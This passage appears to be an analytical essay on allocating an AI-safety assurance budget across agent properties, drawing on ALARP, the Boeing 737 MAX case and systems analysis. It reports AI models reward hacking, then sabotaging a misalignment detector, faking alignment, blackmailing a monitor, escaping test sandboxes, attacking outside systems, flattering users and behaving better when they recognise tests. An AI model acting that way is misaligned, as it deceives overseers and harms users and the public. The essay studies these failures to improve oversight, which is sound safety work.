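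*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends keeping frontier AI risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), partly because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. Weighing costs against benefits doesn't solve that problem, since no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a more useful part of the British approach, which divides risks into those that are unacceptable, those that are broadly acceptable, and those in between, which are tolerable only if they are ALARP. A developer would still have to decide which group a catastrophe of unknown probability belongs in.

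### Dividing $200,000 among seven properties

Suppose the coding company has $200,000 for the year. It runs a licensed model on its own machines, so auditors can examine the model's activations, but the company must maintain its own filter. It counts harm to customers and the public as well as its own losses, as HSE's checklist would require for harm to people.

The table gives illustrative figures for the most expensive check the company is considering for each property. The prices of the proofs and the interpretability audit are close to the earlier estimates.

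| Property and check | Chance of fault | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Price | Saving per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Production data: proof and a week of attacks on the approval service | 30% | 90% | $5m | $1.35m | $45,000 | $30 |
| (b) Secrets: proof and attacks on the data-flow checker | 20% | 80% | $5m | $800,000 | $45,000 | $18 |
| (c) Biological weapons: three weeks of outside attacks on the filter | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | $20bn | $100,000 | $45,000 | $2.20 |
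| (d) Sabotage: interpretability audit | 5% | 20% | $10m | $100,000 | $36,000 | $2.80 |
| (e) Truthful reports: independent log and regular comparison | – | – | – | $101,500 | $25,000 | $4.10 |
| (f) Flattery: full audit | 50% | 90% | $6,000 | $2,700 | $36,000 | $0.08 |
| (g) House style: full audit | 100% | 100% | $7,300 | $7,300 | $36,000 | $0.20 |

**Production data and secrets get proved guards.** A deletion might cause two days of outage at $50,000 a day and destroy data worth $4.9 million, so nearly all the loss is permanent. The company should still buy the cheapest evidence first. A week of a security tester's time costs $6,000 and saves $900,000 if it finds 60% of the dangerous routes. The proof costs the other $39,000 and raises that share to 90%, which saves another $450,000, or about $12 per dollar spent. A leak of records is just as permanent, so the data-flow checker deserves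 similar treatment.

**The filter on biological weapons gets adversarial testing by outsiders.** Attackers will search for its gaps, so testing it with random questions isn't enough. A full outside audit would cost $450,000, more than twice the company's whole budget, so it is better left to the model's developer.

**The budget funds an audit for sabotage, although the audit is weak.** The $10 million loss estimate assumes $10,000 of harm a day for two years before anyone notices, plus $2.7 million in unrecoverable losses. Few other checks have any chance of finding the fault sooner.

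**Truthful reporting gets a medium share of the budget, mostly because it helps assure the other properties.** If 200 false reports a day each waste $1 of someone's time, they cost $73,000 a year. A log that helps staff catch half of them saves $36,500, or about $1.50 for each dollar it costs. If the log also cuts the time needed to discover sabotage from 730 days to 600, and the chance of sabotage is 5%, it saves an expected $65,000 more. Under HSE's checklist, all of a measure's benefits count, even those unrelated to the risk the company adopted it to reduce.

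The log also makes the sabotage audit slightly less valuable, because it reduces the loss the audit could prevent from $10 million to $8.7 million. The audit then saves $87,000, or $2.40 per dollar. Whenever checks overlap, the company has to recalculate the rest of the table after each purchase.

**Checks for flattery and house style stay heuristic.** The first five checks cost $196,000. The remaining $4,000 can pay for an automatic formatter and a monthly run of the paired-ratings test for flattery.

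Properties left to heuristics also need a trigger for review. On these figures, a $36,000 audit of flattery would pay for itself once it could avoid more than $80,000 of harm. If staff take 60 days to notice and correct a problem, that threshold is about $1,300 of harm a day, compared with the assumed $100. The company could set the trigger well below $1,300. It should also repeat the test after every model change, similar to the event-triggered reviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

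### Which placements survive a tenfold error?

According to HSE's checklist, some inputs to such calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. The company's guesses about AI could easily be more uncertain. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) recommends calculating the value of information under every probability consistent with the evidence, then checking whether the conclusion changes. The company can do a rough version by recalculating with each guess ten times higher or lower.

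| Property | Saving per dollar as estimated | After the least favourable tenfold error | Does the placement survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Production data | $30 | $3 | Yes |
| (b) Secrets | $18 | $1.80 | Yes |
| (c) Biological weapons | $2.20 | $0.22 | Only under gross disproportion |
| (d) Sabotage | $2.80 | $0.28 | No |
| (e) Truthful reports | $4.10 | $1.70 | Yes |
| (f) Flattery | $0.08 | $0.80 | Yes |
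| (g) House style | $0.20 | $2 | Yes, because a formatter is cheaper |

The log stays in the budget because it both saves time on false reports and helps expose sabotage. The first benefit remains if the chance of sabotage is really 0.5%, and the second remains if false reports do less harm than expected.

If the company has overestimated the risk tenfold, testing the biological filter would cost about 4.5 times what it saves. That fails an ordinary cost-benefit test but is still within the factor of 10 that HSE suggests for high risks to the public. The testing would also prevent much less harm if the model's weights were public, because an employee could download the model and avoid the filter.

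The sabotage audit is the most doubtful purchase. Its value doesn't keep rising with the chance of sabotage. If the company thought the chance was 50%, it would probably withdraw the agent without waiting for an audit, so the audit would be worth less than the multiplication suggests. Iskandar shows that the value of information may be highest between the extreme guesses, so testing only the extremes can miss the maximum.

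If two estimates were each wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, even the proofs for production data and secrets would no longer be worth buying. The security tester's week would still be worth buying for production data, since it would cost $6,000 and save $9,000.

The table also converts deaths, leaked records and wasted minutes into dollars. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different domains or allocate resources. The company can reasonably trust the gap between production data and flattery, but it should not read much into the difference between $2.20 for biological weapons and $2.80 for sabotage.

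### When the best check is too weak

If the sabotage audit finds nothing, the chance of sabotage falls only from 5% to 4%. With the log in place, the remaining expected loss is about $350,000. More money won't reduce it much if no better audit exists, but limiting what the agent can reach might.

Suppose the company keeps the agent away from login, payment and release code, and this reduces the possible loss to a tenth. The expected loss falls by about $315,000, so the restriction is worthwhile if it costs less than that in lost productivity. The audit is then no longer worth buying, because with only $870,000 at stake, it would cost $36,000 and save $8,700. The company would do better to spend that money on checking that the restriction works. The audit belongs in the budget only if the agent needs access to the restricted code.

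A crude limit may also work for biological weapons. A coding company can block nearly every question about biology and lose little, unless its customers include laboratories. People could still disguise their questions, so the outside specialists should try to get past this block as well.

Sometimes a restriction strong enough to control the danger would also make the agent useless. The company then has to compare the remaining risk with the threshold it set in advance, which might rule out any loss that would close the business or injure someone. Ziosi and colleagues list the options for a risk that is still unacceptable as further mitigation, halting deployment and recalling a released model. A cautious company might first try the agent on copies of its systems with no live passwords. If the agent needs more access than the evidence justifies to do useful work, the company should not deploy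 it for that work.

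## How can the sorting go wrong?

The coding company divided its budget by guessing how likely each fault was, how much harm it would do and how soon staff would respond. Boeing based a hazard rating for the 737 MAX on a similar guess about how pilots would respond to a fault. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### A false assumption behind the rating

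The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A single sensor could trigger MCAS by showing the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

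Boeing rated the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't as "major", the second-lowest of four categories, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it, if necessary with the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other warnings. On the flights that crashed, the control column shook and the pilots got alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither crew began the runaway stabiliser procedure at once. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They worked through three checklists, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor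 and landed safely.

Because MCAS was rated a "major" hazard, Boeing only had to show that the systems supporting it met the requirements for that level. Bloomfield and Rushby note that no single fault in a civil aircraft is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure. A catastrophic rating would therefore have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

This is a serious objection to sorting by severity, because a mistaken low rating also removes the work most likely to expose the mistake. But developers can test the assumptions behind a low rating before they accept it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure consider every alert that could accompany it, but it did not propose abandoning hazard ratings.

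The coding company also relies on how people respond, since a proof about its approval service doesn't show that approvers read what they approve. It could test them by mixing 30 fake requests to delete live tables into a busy month's work. If the approvers refuse all 30, they probably miss fewer than one bad request in ten. If they approve six, the company rated deletions on the false assumption that approvers would reliably catch bad requests.

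### Cheating that spreads to other properties

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before its tests run. A developer could easily group this with lapses in house style, as a nuisance that reviewers can correct.

An Anthropic study from November 2025 suggests that this would be a mistake. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help with their study's code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

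Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect and told the model about ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score between 0 and 1. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while misalignment did not rise in the runs where the model never learned to cheat.

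Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Closing the loopholes.** Jose and Stastny's models did not become more misaligned when they trained on a version of the problems that they couldn't cheat on.
- **Permitting the cheating.** In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Anthropic found that this greatly reduced misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. Jose and Stastny's models still cheated after inoculation, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Another replication, which they cite, found no measurable benefit.
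- **Training on human ratings.** This helped only partly in Anthropic's study. The model behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned in programming.
- **Changing the model's beliefs beforehand.** Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. It then expressed that belief even under challenge, but became more misaligned than the others once it learned to cheat, scoring 0.37 to 0.55.

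The spread also has limits. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to get a better score, which it had never done before this training. But it seemed aligned wherever there was no clear grader, and they found no evidence of research sabotage. They warn that the problem would have been hard to detect with normal alignment tests.

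A company that ranks each property by its own direct harm will undervalue those that affect other properties. It can correct this by updating its ratings together. Suppose it puts the chance of sabotage by its agent at 5%, then finds that the agent regularly cheats on coding tests. If 90% of sabotaging agents cheat like this and 30% of other agents do, the chance of sabotage rises to about 14%. A cheap check on a minor property can therefore change the rating of a major one, and closing the loopholes in the tests may cost much less than an audit for sabotage.

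The check still has to measure cheating properly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Tests by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, support this only in part. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on one benchmark, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on one task, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while barely affecting the previous version. The experiment took only a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that some of the improvement comes from the model recognising tests.

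### A property that ranked too low

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

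The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release even when the model's metrics looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early.

The failure was obvious and OpenAI reversed it within days, which could be seen as heuristic treatment working as intended, but later evidence weakens that defence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, so user ratings are a poor way to detect this failure.

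A lawsuit alleges much worse harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. He died two weeks before the April update, so if the allegation is true, withdrawing that update addressed only the most visible part of the problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. A change in the model's manner can therefore reach many vulnerable people, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

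The right rating for flattery depends on who uses the model and for what. The coding company assumed that flattery costs it $100 a day, which may be reasonable if engineers only ask about code. Suppose it then offers the agent to the public as a general adviser, and flattery contributes to one $5 million harm every ten years. That averages about $1,370 a day, just above the level at which a full audit would pay for itself. The company would need to change the rating when it opened the service, because the first serious harm could be years away.

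### A safeguard that everyone took for granted

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then began looking for break-ins by its Claude models. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it reported the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that there had been break-ins by models under test.

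In Anthropic's cases, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the environment, both assumed it was isolated. According to *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, neither knew about the connection until additional monitoring revealed it.

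Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests and was reasonable as long as the machines were isolated. It later found that the classifiers it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed first. The danger came from having an open connection and no safeguards at the same time, and a team that rated each risk separately could have considered either one tolerable.

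A list of dangerous capabilities can leave out an important one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, points out that offensive hacking was not one of the four threats in Anthropic's scaling policy. Yet it drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else.

Developers can't rank a hazard that nobody has listed, but outsiders had already described this one. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* included a scenario in which a test environment had a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The reviewers judged the scenario moderately plausible without extra defences, and said developers should expect human error. They were writing about another company and described many other routes to harm, so they didn't predict Anthropic's incidents, one of which had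 already happened unnoticed in January. Still, a developer that asked outsiders to add to its list could have learned of the hazard.

The developer can also write down what its tests and safeguards depend on, then check those assumptions automatically. Before each run, a small program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it succeeded. This check would take almost no effort and would probably have exposed the misconfiguration. It would not help where testers give a model outside access on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its own test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic notes that such access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

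Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed outside cyber testing of unreleased models after a pause of several weeks. Partners must now meet set requirements before they run these models without cyber safeguards.

Anthropic also miscategorised the incidents at first, describing them in July as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. If Anthropic had kept its first explanation, it might have repaired the network without addressing the models' behaviour.

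### When the developer rates the danger and pays for the evidence

Boeing did its own safety assessment of MCAS, which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reviewed and accepted. Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS action in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

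This doesn't prove that money caused the low rating. The FAA's own guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond correctly, so a company with no such incentive might have made the same mistake.

A developer can also underrate a danger without hiding anything. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cost the developer $5 million and other people $45 million. A $100,000 audit would find it half the time. The audit would save the developer only $25,000 on average, so the developer would see it as a waste of money, but the average saving is $250,000 when other people's losses are included.

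The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer set the rating. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers assess criticality themselves, then compare their answer with the developer's. This takes much less time than gathering the evidence, since a rating may take days and an audit months. The FAA's experience shows that reviewers also have to question the developer's assumptions, because a second approval based on the same assumptions adds little.

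Outsiders still depend on the developer for information. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts for an independent investigation of its incidents, and let employees share confidential information. The agreement first ran for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but any extension requires both sides to agree.

### Should analysis of the whole system replace sorting?

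Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact in unsafe ways. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, and someone who grades parts or properties one by one will miss hazards that arise from their interactions. Taken to its conclusion, the argument suggests that developers should analyse the whole system instead of sorting properties.

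Leveson's method, which Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

The third step considers four possibilities. For the approval service's decision to block a command, the coding company might write:

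| How blocking could be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The service fails to block when it should | The agent deletes data through a cloud interface that the service doesn't cover |
| Blocking itself does harm | The service doesn't recognise a command to stop a faulty clean-up job, so it blocks the command and the job keeps deleting |
| The service blocks at the wrong time | It blocks a job after the agent has already deleted three of ten linked tables |
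| The block ends too soon or lasts too long | The service lifts the block for one approved deletion and doesn't restore it |

The faulty clean-up job would probably not appear on a list of things the agent must never do, because the safeguard causes the harm.

The April review of DeepMind's safety case is good evidence for this approach. Its reviewers modelled an AI system as eleven components, including the staff who assign work, the model's memory and the response to incidents. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the model itself. By analysing the whole system, the reviewers found routes to severe harm that need neither the stealth nor the situational awareness DeepMind had tested for.

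Whole-system analysis can produce a better list of scenarios, but somebody still has to decide which of them deserve expensive evidence. The reviewers ended up rating theirs. They considered it fairly plausible that a model would disable safeguards, for example, and much less plausible that it would help to make a biological weapon.

It is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the model's uses. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that companies building applications must do much of the hazard analysis. Even a careful team can only include the connections it thinks of. Before 2025, a team might well have diagrammed the whole training process without suspecting that cheating on coding tests could lead to sabotage.

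The strong conclusion therefore goes too far, but the coding company should analyse its whole system before it ranks anything. If it keeps the agent away from critical code and drops the $36,000 sabotage audit, that money would pay two people $150 an hour each to work on the analysis for three weeks.

### Minimum checks, new ratings and independent raters

A more modest response is to keep sorting but give every property at least a minimum check, which would limit the damage from a wrong rating. For example, a reviewer could read 300 random tasks and check each one for failures of all seven properties. At five minutes a task, this would take 25 hours and cost $3,750. If the reviewer would recognise a failure and finds none, the failure rate is probably below 1%. A check like this could catch flattery as common as GPT-4o's, but it would almost certainly miss rare sabotage.

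Ratings also need review triggers that can take effect before harm occurs. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it had no measurable condition for ending that coverage sooner. Its outside reviewers recommend reassessment after a model update, a jump in ability, a change in how people use the system or new information about threats. An accident at another developer should also trigger a review, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own.

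If the company spends four hours reassessing each property after every monthly update, the work costs $50,400 a year, a quarter of its budget. If each rating lists its assumptions, as Brundage and colleagues want for audit findings, the company can reassess only the ratings that a change affects.

A new rating is no better than the old one if people repeat the same test. Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 and had pilots evaluate the hazards again in a simulator. The rating stayed the same, and the safety assessment still didn't consider the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause. Whoever reassesses a rating should therefore try to disprove its assumptions.

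Whoever rates the properties should not control the budget or the release date. But someone who bears none of the cost may rate everything as critical, and then the ratings no longer help anyone choose which properties to spend more on. The company could require raters to justify every high rating with a plausible route to serious harm and every low rating with a tested assumption. If two raters still disagree, it could use the higher rating until someone has gathered enough evidence to lower it.
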